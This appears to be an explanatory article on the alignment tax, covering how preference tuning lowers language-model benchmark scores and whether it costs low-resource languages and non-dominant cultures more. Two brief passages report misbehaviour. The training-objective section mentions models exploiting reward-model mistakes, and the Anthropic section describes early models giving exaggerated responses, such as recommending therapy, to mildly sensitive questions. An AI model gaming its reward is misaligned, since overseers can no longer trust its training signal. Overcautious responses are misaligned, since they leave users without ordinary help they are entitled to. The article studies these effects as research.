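# The pluralistic alignment tax: what it costs to tune language models to non-dominant cultural values

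## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and keep to certain values. Researchers call this further training alignment. A model may score lower on an exam after alignment, and this drop is called the alignment tax. The pluralistic alignment tax is the idea that the drop is larger for people whose languages or values are poorly represented in the training data. On this view, alignment lowers a model's performance more for Swahili speakers than for English speakers, or aligning a model to Kenyan values lowers its performance more than aligning it to American ones.

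### From base model to assistant

The first stage of training produces a base model, which can only continue a text. It has learned a great deal about language and many facts, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example prompts with the answers they want and train the model to reproduce those answers. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, SFT mainly teaches a model to put its answers in the right format.

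Preference tuning then trains the model on comparisons between answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual steps of the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The SFT model writes several answers to each prompt, and people rank them. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Training usually also penalizes large departures from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

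*What Broke & Why* notes that some developers now skip preference tuning when they train models for reasoning or for work as agents. They start from a model that already follows instructions and go straight to reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. No program can check whether an answer about marriage or religion is good, so preference comparisons, and who makes them, still matter for values.

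*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared models at the AI company Anthropic using judges who were US-based contractors from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. They had simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. Other models now do much of this judging. For the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 response pairs in which a rule of thumb picked the winner, another 125,000 in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did, and 10,000 from multi-turn conversations. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an existing open reward model and collected no new human labels. An automatic judge may pass on its own biases, so using one does not settle whose values count.

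According to *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), standard alignment assumes that a small set of annotators and one fixed set of values can represent everyone. Broader data exists, but its coverage is limited. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces its own dataset, counts only three non-Western countries in Community Alignment, a preference dataset that improves on earlier ones.

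### From lost time to lost points

The idea of an alignment tax began as an estimate of time. In a 2017 page now on the Alignment Forum, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared two advanced AI projects that have the same ideas and similar computing power. One takes every shortcut, while the other hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. He supported this mostly by analogy. Space probes that nobody can repair after launch need far more checking, and NASA has written nearly bug-free code at a hundred times the usual cost per line.

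The word "tax" came later. Wiktionary traces *alignment tax* to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. In the talk, published as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), Christiano described a tension between making AI robustly try to do what its user wants and making it competent. He defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Developers can accept the tax, or researchers can find ways to reduce it.

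LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page defines the term broadly, counting developer time and extra computing power as well as lost performance. The extremes are "no tax", where alignment does not reduce performance and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, and "max tax", where alignment destroys all performance and is impossible in practice.

Askell and colleagues measured the alignment tax by comparing models' benchmark scores with and without a long prompt before each task. The prompt contained fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size. They titled these results "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" because the prompt could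 either lower or raise performance. A prompt is a mild form of alignment, and they warned that stronger methods might still reduce performance.

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, later described three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the researcher time, computing power and pay for human feedback that alignment requires. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay alignment adds before release. Leike also suggested measuring a performance tax in computing power. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match the baseline's score, the tax is 100%, because the model uses twice as much computing power.

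Most experiments now measure only the performance tax, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as a subtraction:

*alignment tax = score before alignment − score after alignment*

Both scores come from the same test. A positive result means a loss, and a negative result means a gain. The narrow definition makes the tax measurable, but it leaves out things that matter a good deal for pluralism. For example, a benchmark score would not reflect the money and months needed to recruit annotators in forty countries.

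Papers differ even on the narrow meaning of "alignment tax". *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) uses the term for what happens to a model's English after developers align it in another language. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses it for the shifts in a model's other values when developers train it towards one of them. Those shifts could occur without lowering the model's score on any test.

### What pluralism asks of a model

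"Pluralistic" also has several meanings. The usual reference, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), defines three kinds of pluralism. A model with Overton pluralism presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A model with steerable pluralism answers faithfully from a perspective that a user or developer specifies. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

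Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, compare three kinds of pluralistic model using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton model would present the cases for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for leaving access as it is. A steerable model, told to put people with limited mobility first, would reason from that priority throughout. If residents split 50, 30 and 20% among the options, a distributional model would give the three answers in those proportions.

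The choice of population matters as much as the kind of pluralism. In another of their examples, a country has two groups of equal size, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other favour option A. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still matches the national average of 50% exactly, but it is badly wrong about both groups. A good match to "Kenyan values" could hide this kind of error. Wu and Bodhwani also found that research using countries or regions as its reference covers steerable and distributional pluralism, and found no eligible work on Overton pluralism. Studies of what a model loses when it is tuned to a country's values therefore provide little evidence about models that present many views at once.

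Sorensen and colleagues argue that RLHF as usually practised fits a model to the "average" human preference and treats disagreement as noise. That may make the model less pluralistic. A loss of pluralism differs from an alignment tax, which is a loss of performance, and either can occur without the other.

### Two claims under one name

"Pluralistic alignment tax" has no settled definition. It can refer to at least two claims, and each needs its own evidence.

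- Claim A: ordinary alignment, with whatever preference data a developer happens to use, costs some languages and cultures more than others.
- Claim B: tuning a model to non-dominant values, meaning values common in a population that the training text and preference data represent poorly, costs more than tuning it to dominant ones.

Claim A is about the side effects of alignment, which nearly every commercial model goes through. If it is true, users in some places get a worse product from a procedure that nobody designed with them in mind. Claim B is about whether a government or company that wants a model with local values must accept a weaker one. Claim A could be true and claim B false, for instance if English-centred alignment damages a model's Swahili while tuning on Kenyan values does no special harm.

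### Separating the tax from the gap

Models often do worse in some languages than in English, and it is tempting to read the shortfall as a tax. The language gap is the English score minus the score in another language, for one model on one test. It can exist before any alignment at all, and simple algebra relates it to the tax. Call the other language L. Each score after alignment equals the score before it minus the tax, so

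*gap after = (English before − tax in English) − (L before − tax in L)*

and, after rearranging,

*gap after = gap before + tax in L − tax in English.*

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Before alignment | After alignment | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 79 | 1 |
| Swahili | 55 | 51 | 4 |
| Language gap | 25 | 28 | |

The gap grows from 25 points to 28 (25 + 4 − 1). Someone who tested only the finished model might blame alignment for all 28 points. But alignment added only 3 of them. The other 25 were already in the base model, so changing the preference data would not be the obvious way to reduce them.

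The same final gap can arise without either language's score falling. Suppose alignment lifts English from 80 to 84 and Swahili from 55 to 56. Both taxes are negative, and the gap again ends at 28. Alignment has still favoured English, so a weaker form of claim A holds, but "tax" is a poor name for a smaller gain. This case is realistic. When *CONGRAD* (2025) tested a method of multilingual preference tuning in ten languages on Global MMLU, a translated version of the general-knowledge exam MMLU, scores rose slightly.

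A test of claim A therefore needs scores from before and after alignment, in at least two languages. Those scores need careful interpretation. *CONGRAD* attributes the tuned model's higher scores to better instruction following, which helped it use the five worked examples in each prompt. Such a gain adds no knowledge and could hide a real loss. Askell and colleagues also found that small formatting details changed Lambada scores by much more than their alignment prompt did.

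The tax is also hard to measure when a base model scores near chance, because alignment can't lower its score much further. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared base and aligned models in 101 languages on a test where guessing earns 50%. For the largest Gemma 4 model, the tax was 7.1 points in the best-resourced languages, 11.3 in the middle tier and 7.5 in the tier with little or no training data. For TinyAya, a much smaller model, it was 4.4 points in the best-resourced tier and only 0.3 in the lowest. The base models already scored close to 50% in the lowest tier, so TinyAya's small drop there doesn't show that alignment spares low-resource languages. The paper's main measure divides the tax by the base model's score above chance, which gives the share of real ability that alignment removed.

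The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. If English loses 4 points and Swahili loses 3 from their base scores in the invented example, on an exam where guessing earns 25%, English has lost more points. But Swahili has lost a larger share of its score above chance, 3 of 30 points (10%) compared with 4 of 55 (about 7%) for English. Neither measure is simply the right one. Points are easier to interpret, and shares become unstable when the base score is barely above chance, because a small error in the score then changes the share a lot. A finding that holds on both measures deserves more confidence than one that holds on only one.

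### Why claim B needs a control

Suppose a team tunes a model on survey answers from Kenya and its MMLU score falls by 3 points. Some or all of that drop may come from the additional training rather than from Kenyan values, since almost any further training can make a model forget some of what it could do before. To separate the two effects, the team needs to tune a second copy of the same starting model by the same method, on the same number of answers to the same questions, from a dominant culture such as the United States. Claim B is about the difference between the two drops. If the second copy loses 1 point, the difference is 2 points; if it also loses 3, tuning to Kenyan values causes no extra loss.

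The Kenyan and American training data should also be in the same language. If the Kenyan answers were in Swahili and the American ones in English, the comparison would mix the effect of the values with the effect of the language. A model can learn a language without adopting the values of its speakers. *PLURAL* cites earlier work on regional models that are "fluent but foreign", meaning that they pick up local syntax but still reflect American values.

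The two copies should also have moved about equally far towards their targets, because a run that barely changed the model will show a small alignment tax whatever the values were. Equal progress removes the most obvious unfairness in the comparison but not every difference, since *Value Alignment Tax* found that training runs with similar gains on the target value could shift other values in very different ways.

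Published numbers can be hard to interpret without such a comparison. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) reports that training a model to predict the values of population subgroups lowered a score for stylistic fit with an assigned persona by 0.6 percentage points. The paper treats the result as preliminary because the drop is small and the score is unreliable. Even a large, reliably measured drop would support claim B only if matching training on dominant values lowered the score less.

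### What could cause an uneven tax

If either claim holds, there are several candidate explanations, and they predict different things.

Scarce data is the most familiar explanation for the tax. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) reports that developers optimize most models for English and a few other high-resource languages, partly because there is so little data for the rest. An ability learned from little text may be easier to disrupt. If so, the tax should shrink as developers add text in the language, even if they don't change the alignment data.

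The reward signal may also be weaker. The position paper *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* puts the accuracy of reward models in low-resource languages at 49 to 50%. With two answers to choose from, that is no better than chance, so preference tuning would push the model in more or less random directions. The damage should be absent after SFT and appear during preference tuning, so testing the model between the two stages could detect it.

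Forgetting is a third candidate. Sun and colleagues describe how safety training can change the weights that support a model's general abilities, which they present as one of several sources of the tax, alongside poorly chosen data and badly calibrated refusals. For claim B, forgetting alone would also cause a loss in the control run. The loss would be larger for non-dominant values only if learning them required larger changes to the model. That is plausible. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* found unequal benefits across subgroups even with carefully balanced training data, and suggested that this is because some groups' values are closer to what the model has already absorbed.

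The last possible cause of a lower score is the test itself. An exam written in one country can count that country's usual answer as the correct one. A model tuned to another culture may then lose points for an answer that people there would accept, even though its ability has not declined. Translating the exam would not fix this. If this is the cause, the loss should not appear on a test written by people from that culture.

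## The gap between languages on the same exam

A gap between English and Swahili scores is informative only if the two exams are equally hard. A parallel benchmark meets this condition because it has the same questions in every language. If a model answers a chemistry question correctly in English but incorrectly in Swahili, the difference comes from the language or from luck, and the luck averages out over thousands of questions.

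Many of these tests start from MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to US law. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) extended it to 42 languages, including English. The team ran every question through Google Translate and recruited people to correct part of the output. Paid professionals reviewed Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish. Volunteers worked on eleven more languages, each of which needed at least 50 human-checked questions. For another ten, including German, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, the team used professional translations that OpenAI had already published. The other sixteen have only machine translations.

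### Scores in 2024 and 2026

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives Global MMLU results for its current Claude models, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. Anthropic's earlier *Multilingual Support* page, for the Claude 3.5 models, gives raw scores on OpenAI's translations of MMLU. Dividing those by the English score of 90.1% puts both sets of results on the same scale. Singh and colleagues class Swahili and Yoruba as low-resource languages and Bengali as mid-resource.

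| Score as % of the model's English score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spanish | 96.9 | 99.8 | 98.1 |
| German | 94.0 | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| Bengali | 85.9 | 99.2 | 95.4 |
| Swahili | 83.9 | 99.2 | 94.0 |
| Yoruba | 64.9 | 98.5 | 87.0 |

The gap has narrowed a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58.5% in Yoruba, 31.6 points below its English score. For Fable 5.2, the Yoruba gap is at most about 1.5 points, since its English score can't exceed 100%.

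Different questions don't explain the change, because Global MMLU uses the same OpenAI translations for German, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. But the testing conditions did change, with the newer models reasoning at the highest effort setting before they answered. Anthropic also left out questions that went unanswered or that safety filters blocked, up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score. That is more than Fable 5.2's shortfall in Yoruba, so the order of the languages in its column means little.

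Longer reasoning is probably not the full explanation. Anthropic's 2025 models also had extended reasoning, yet Claude Opus 4.1 reached only 80.3% of its English score in Yoruba and 89.8% in Swahili. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, also from 2025, started further behind, at 52.7% in Yoruba, compared with 87.0% for Haiku 5.5.

OpenAI's models show a similar trend over an earlier period. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 89.7% in English and 31.7% in Yoruba on translated school science questions, a gap of 58 points, while the gap for GPT-4o was 29 points. The later change from o3 to the reasoning version of GPT-5 was much smaller. MultiLingual's *GPT-5*, a trade-press article, describes the newer model as marginally better in Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba and slightly worse in Spanish and German.

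A model could do well on translated questions partly because it has memorized the English originals, which have been public since 2020. Anthropic describes two exams with local material that help check for this: INCLUDE, which takes questions in 44 languages from regional academic and professional exams, and MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports averages of 94.0% on Global MMLU and 93.0% on MILU. For the earlier Fable 5, a reader's summary of the *System Card* gives 90.5% on INCLUDE. The high scores are therefore not confined to translated questions, but an average of 93% over eleven languages could still include a weak score in one of them, and the exams in different languages may not be equally hard.

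Older open models have a much wider gap. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, scored 70.3% in English and 40.1% in Swahili on MMLU-ProX, a harder parallel exam, according to results quoted in the research note *30-point English-Swahili performance gap with clear language family hierarchy* (2026). Researchers often run alignment tax experiments on open models of about that age, so their findings may not carry over to a model that does almost as well in Swahili as in English.

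Choosing among four answers is also easier than writing. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), models translated text through a series of languages and back to the original, and the score reflected the errors in the final version. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 with high-resource languages, 89.9 with medium-resource ones and 75.4 with low-resource African and South American ones. The next-best model scored 43.7 on the low-resource group.

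Translation is improving too. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, average translation scores in low-resource languages rose from 0.33 among the earliest models to 0.51, with the best recent models at about 0.74. The gap with high-resource languages narrowed over the same releases. A Yoruba speaker who asks a model to write a letter may still notice a difference in quality that no longer appears in exam scores.

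### Causes that come before alignment

All these scores come from finished models, but much of the gap probably existed before alignment. In the study of 101 languages, base models already scored close to chance in the languages with the least training data.

The usual explanation for the gap is the amount of text available in each language. Singh and colleagues attribute lower scores in low-resource languages to a shortage of good training data. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation in which ChatGPT had large gaps in some languages that are rare in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and a major source of training text. That is a correlation, and languages with little text online often have other disadvantages, such as fewer good test translations.

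The same review describes a study that translated four tests into 198 languages. Models scored higher on the low-resource languages that researchers usually test than on a broader set of low-resource languages. Swahili and Yoruba are two of the usual choices, so the near-parity in Anthropic's table may not extend to languages that developers rarely test.

Tokenizers can add to the disadvantage. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. Many tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and merge sequences that occur often in a sample of writing. The English word "day" takes three bytes, one per letter, and is common enough to become a single token. The Yoruba word for day, "ọjọ́", also has three letters but takes nine bytes: three for each dotted ọ, one for the j and two for the accent. A tokenizer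 with merges for the dotted letter and the accent, but not for the whole word, would cut it into four tokens. Without any of those merges, it would produce nine.

With more tokens, the model needs more steps to read or write the same sentence. Less text fits into what the model can take in at once, and users pay more when they are charged by the token.

The script alone doesn't determine how well a model does. Hindi letters take three bytes each and Swahili letters only one, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 80.5% in Hindi and 75.6% in Swahili. A tokenizer also learns more merges for a language that is common in its sample, so poor tokenization is partly another effect of scarce text. A better tokenizer may help, though there is little evidence for this. An early version of Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale's *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) links part of GPT-4o's reported multilingual improvement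 to a more representative tokenizer, and notes that other researchers have criticized it.

Some of the measured gap comes from faulty translations of the exam. Reviewers of Global MMLU's machine translations edited 36.9% of the samples they checked, although some edits only improved fluency. *Gold vs. Translation* cites an analysis of XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, in which inconsistent translations accounted for accuracy differences of up to 10 points. The effect was worst in low-resource languages.

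The 2026 scores suggest that bad translations were a limited problem in Yoruba. If they had made many questions unanswerable, Fable 5.2 could hardly have reached 98.5% of its English score. So most of the 31.6-point gap in 2024 was probably a real weakness of the model tested then, unless newer models are good at guessing what a garbled question meant or recognize it from the English original.

Translation errors are less of a problem for measuring an alignment tax. A question that makes no sense in Yoruba lowers the model's score both before and after alignment, so its effect mostly cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

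### Which culture the exam covers

Even when translated well, a question about US law still tests knowledge of US law. To find out how common such questions are, Singh and colleagues asked 200 annotators to review 2,850 of the English originals, 50 from each subject. At least three annotators judged each question. It counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of them said that answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, a region or a dialect of English.

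By this standard, 792 questions (28%) were culturally sensitive. One asks about the opportunity costs of a "Mom & Pop" business, and another asks which statement about voting behaviour in the United States is false. The sensitive questions were heavily Western:

- 86.5% of the culture labels were Western, 4% South Asian and 1.1% African.
- 64.5% of the region labels were North America and 20.4% Europe.
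- 73.9% of the questions on Western culture required knowledge of the United States.

Annotators marked 68% of the humanities questions as sensitive, but only about 3% of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language on the whole sample, on the sensitive questions alone, and on the neutral questions alone. Averaged across languages, the models moved a total of 7.3 places from the whole-sample ranking on the sensitive questions and 3.7 places on the neutral ones. This difference overstates the effect of culture, because the neutral questions make up 72% of the sample and a ranking based on them would stay closer to the overall ranking even if the questions had been split at random.

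For a model tuned to another culture, the audit gives a way to examine a lower score. If the two kinds of question occur in the audited proportions, then

*change in MMLU score = 0.72 × change on neutral questions + 0.28 × change on sensitive questions.*

Suppose a model's score falls by 2.8 points after a team tunes it to Kenyan values. The model may have lost 2.8 points on both the sensitive questions and the others, which would suggest that it had become weaker in general. Or it may have lost 10 points on the sensitive questions and none on the others. In that case it would be as good at mathematics and medicine as before, and the lower score would mostly reflect worse answers about the United States and Europe.

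Such a loss can still reflect lost knowledge, because over half of the sensitive questions (54.7%) needed only regional knowledge. For example, it is true in Nairobi too that 40-year-olds in the United States vote more than 20-year-olds, so a model that no longer gets this right has lost some knowledge. Annotators also marked every sampled question in the subject Moral Scenarios as sensitive. Values could change the answers there, but the instructions specify US moral standards, so a model with Kenyan values should still be able to give the expected answer. The exam's Western slant could explain some of a tuned model's loss, though probably less than the 28% figure suggests.

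The exam is worse at measuring gains. In the published version of their paper, Singh and colleagues note that they kept the original questions and added none about other cultures. Only a few of the audited questions were about African culture, so a model could learn a lot about Kenya and barely improve its score. A fairer test would report scores on the neutral questions separately and add an exam written in Kenya.

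### Better language skills and local values

Adding languages to the training data doesn't necessarily add much cultural content. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million pieces of text from public datasets. They found cultural content in 65% of the sampled text for training base models, 12% of the prompts in a large SFT dataset, 18% of those in a preference dataset and under 1% of those in a reasoning dataset. As they added languages to a dataset, the text covered more places, but the share of cultural content soon stopped rising.

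These percentages are rough because human annotators often disagreed about what counted as cultural. The datasets also come from different projects, so the decline doesn't describe the training of any single model. A low share of cultural prompts doesn't prove that later training removes what a model has already learned about a culture.

Rystrøm and colleagues tested whether better multilingual ability brings a model closer to local values. They compared three sizes of Google's Gemma, three sizes of the open model OLMo, and three successive OpenAI models up to GPT-4o. They asked each model, in Danish, Dutch, English, and Portuguese, to imagine surveying random people on topics such as same-sex marriage and write their answers. They didn't name a country, because real users seldom mention their nationality.

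Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, then labelled each imagined answer as for, against or neither. The score left out the "neither" answers, so seven for, one against and two neither would give 7/8. The researchers compared these scores with the real shares of people in favour, taken from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which together cover 92 countries. A high correlation meant that positions with more support in the imagined answers also tended to have more support in the real population.

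They then tested whether models with better scores on language benchmarks also had higher correlations, after allowing for how consistently each model answered. A positive number in the table means agreement with human values rose with language ability.

| Model family | Danish | Dutch | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| OLMo | 0.44 | 0.29 | no clear relation | no clear relation |
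| OpenAI | no clear relation | no clear relation | −0.24 | −0.30 |

Better language skills were associated with closer agreement in every language for Gemma, in two for OLMo and in none for OpenAI's models. Each family has only three models, so any one of them can change the result a lot. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that values improve automatically as language skills do. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that early gains in language skills may help because a model learns to follow instructions in the language, after which other influences, such as the preferences of developers and annotators, matter more.

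The highest correlations were around 0.7, but opinions in most pairs of the countries studied correlate at 0.7 to 0.95 on a similar measure. A model could therefore score fairly well for Denmark by reproducing another country's opinions.

For that reason, the direct comparison between local and American values is more useful. In English, all nine models were closer to American opinion than to opinion in other English-speaking countries. All nine also leaned American in Portuguese, but only one did in Danish and none did in Dutch. Rystrøm and colleagues chose Danish and Dutch because each is spoken mainly in one country. A model's Danish answers should resemble Danish opinion if its values came mostly from the base model's training text, and lean American if they came mostly from later training, which relies heavily on English.

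The results favour the original text, at least for two well-documented European languages. They also count against the idea that English-centred alignment always replaces local values with American ones. But all nine models were finished versions, and only comparing them with their base versions could show how much alignment had changed the Danish answers.

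## InstructGPT and the first measured losses from alignment

OpenAI published an early comparison of language models before and after alignment training, using public benchmarks of language skill. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained three sizes of the base model GPT-3 with SFT and RLHF and called the results InstructGPT. Paul Christiano, who had defined the alignment tax three years earlier, was on the team. The largest model had 175 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

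Human judges preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the largest GPT-3. But InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several benchmarks.

### The labelers and their data

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write example answers and rank the models' answers, four to nine at a time. Nineteen of them answered a demographic survey. The largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%), and three quarters of respondents were under 35.

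The labelers were therefore not mainly Western by nationality. But they followed written instructions from OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with those researchers about which answers were better and which texts were sensitive, so their nationalities are weak evidence of whose values the data contained. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the models to a specific group's preferences and not to human values in general. A second set of labelers, who had produced no training data, liked InstructGPT about as much as the first set did. But they came from the same two companies, so this doesn't show that people elsewhere would agree.

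Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. An automatic classifier labelled about 96% of the 110,000 entries as English, and the team thought the true share might be 99% or more. That leaves about 4,400 entries, or perhaps 1,100 or fewer, for at least twenty other languages, including Swahili.

During training, the labelers put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm, and OpenAI did not train these models to refuse requests. The losses were therefore a side effect of making the models more helpful.

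### Which scores fell

The table gives results for the largest model when each prompt included worked examples. The last column is for a version of RLHF that also trained the model on some of GPT-3's original training text.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage, some unanswerable) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a passage) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
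| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether a statement follows from a passage) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Without the added text, the tax was almost 18 points on SQuAD and 13 on translation, while the RTE score rose by nearly 10 points. A separate model tuned only with SFT scored 65.9 on SQuAD and 35.1 on translation, which suggests that most of both losses arose during reinforcement learning.

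The translation score fell by a third, the largest proportional drop in the table. Translation is the only one of these tests that involves another language, but the drop is limited evidence of lost ability because the score measures overlap with a human translation. A model that has picked up a freer or chattier style can lose points while understanding French as well as before.

### The training objective

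The version with added text maximizes this quantity:

*objective = average of [r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ · average of log π(z)*

Here x is a customer's prompt, y is the model's answer, and z is a passage from GPT-3's original training text. π is the probability that the current model gives to a piece of text, and π₀ is the probability under the SFT model that reinforcement learning started from.

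- *r(x, y)* is the reward model's score for the answer. On its own, this term would push the model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers that exploit its mistakes.
- *β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))* is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If an answer is now ten times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 2.3. With OpenAI's setting of β = 0.02, the penalty is about 0.05 points of reward.
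- *γ · log π(z)* is the added text. It falls when the model gets worse at predicting the original text, so training has to preserve that ability while it pursues reward. OpenAI set γ to 27.8 and used eight passages for every answer the model wrote in training. In the plain version of RLHF, γ is 0.

The last term recovered all of the loss on SQuAD and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation, and the labelers' preferences hardly changed. Recovery was more uneven when the prompts had no worked examples. In that setting, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and the added text raised it only to 15.2.

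Ouyang and colleagues tested a stronger drift penalty, which needs no extra text, on the smallest model. They raised β as far as 2, a hundred times the usual value, but SQuAD and DROP scores still did not recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so a model can stay close to its starting point on requests for stories and marketing ideas while its reading comprehension gets worse.

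### How a model forgets

Forgetting happens because each training step changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the error on the current examples, without accounting for the effect on other skills that use the same weights.

In an invented model with only two weights, raising the first by one unit cuts the error on the new goal by 3 but adds 1 to the error on an old skill. Raising the second by one unit cuts the error on the new goal by 4 and doesn't affect the old skill. A training step in the steepest direction might raise the weights by 0.3 and 0.4. That step lowers the error on the new goal by 2.5 (3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4) and raises the error on the old skill by 0.3. Training a real model takes thousands of such steps across billions of weights.

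If the training data had included examples of the old skill, the error on those examples would have counted too, and the step would have changed the first weight less. Skills missing from the new data don't get this protection. That fits the InstructGPT results, because OpenAI's customers mostly asked for writing and ideas. Labelers classed only about 3% of the prompts as questions about a supplied text, the skill that SQuAD tests.

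Ouyang and colleagues did not test whether alignment training harmed skills in low-resource languages more than skills in English. Swahili skills may have been more vulnerable, because Swahili was almost absent from OpenAI's alignment data. But InstructGPT could follow some instructions in French and other languages despite having seen very few such instructions in training, although it often replied in English. If skills in different languages share weights, training in English could improve a model's Swahili as well as damage it. Later experiments measured the tax in individual languages.

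### Model size and negative taxes

A month after OpenAI's paper, Anthropic reported a much more favourable result. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of many sizes to be helpful and avoid harm, then averaged their scores on seven English tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and TriviaQA. RLHF lowered the small models' scores, but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights scored higher than their base versions when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did. The paper's answer to whether alignment harms the abilities of large models is "an almost-categorical no".

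The aligned model's lead over the base model disappeared when both were given worked examples, which show a model what kind of answer the test requires. If RLHF had added knowledge, the lead should have remained. RLHF therefore probably made the model better at recognizing what kind of answer was required without examples. This helps users, who rarely supply them.

Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models lose less because they forget less during further training, but they mention two complications. The human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better. Their multiple-choice format, which lists the options in the prompt, also tends to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores.

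Askell and colleagues found a similar pattern on programming tests with only a prompt, but OpenAI's results show the opposite. Before the team added the original text, the tax on SQuAD was 10.8 points for the smallest InstructGPT, 10.0 for the middle one and 17.8 for the largest. On translation it was 9.7, 5.5 and 13.3. The largest model also lost the most on QuAC, DROP and HellaSwag.

So size alone does not protect a model from these losses. The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement, since OpenAI's biggest losses were on tasks where the model has to write out an answer, and most of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice. It can't explain all of it, because both used HellaSwag, and scores on it fell at OpenAI but rose at Anthropic. The training also differed in that OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion weights for every size of InstructGPT, which may have been a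 poor match for the largest, a model almost thirty times the reward model's size.

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, the two goals of Anthropic's training, was also weaker in larger models. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight lowered a reward model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% at the smallest size and by 1.5% at the largest. Benchmarks can miss the effects of this conflict. Earlier in the project, many models answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated response, such as recommending therapy when a user expressed mild displeasure. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

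*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay for AI safety researchers, goes further and argues that alignment can make a system more capable. Its main example is RLHF, which the leading AI companies all adopted. The essay attributes this more to competition than to concern about safety, because GPT-4 is far more useful than its base version as well as better behaved.

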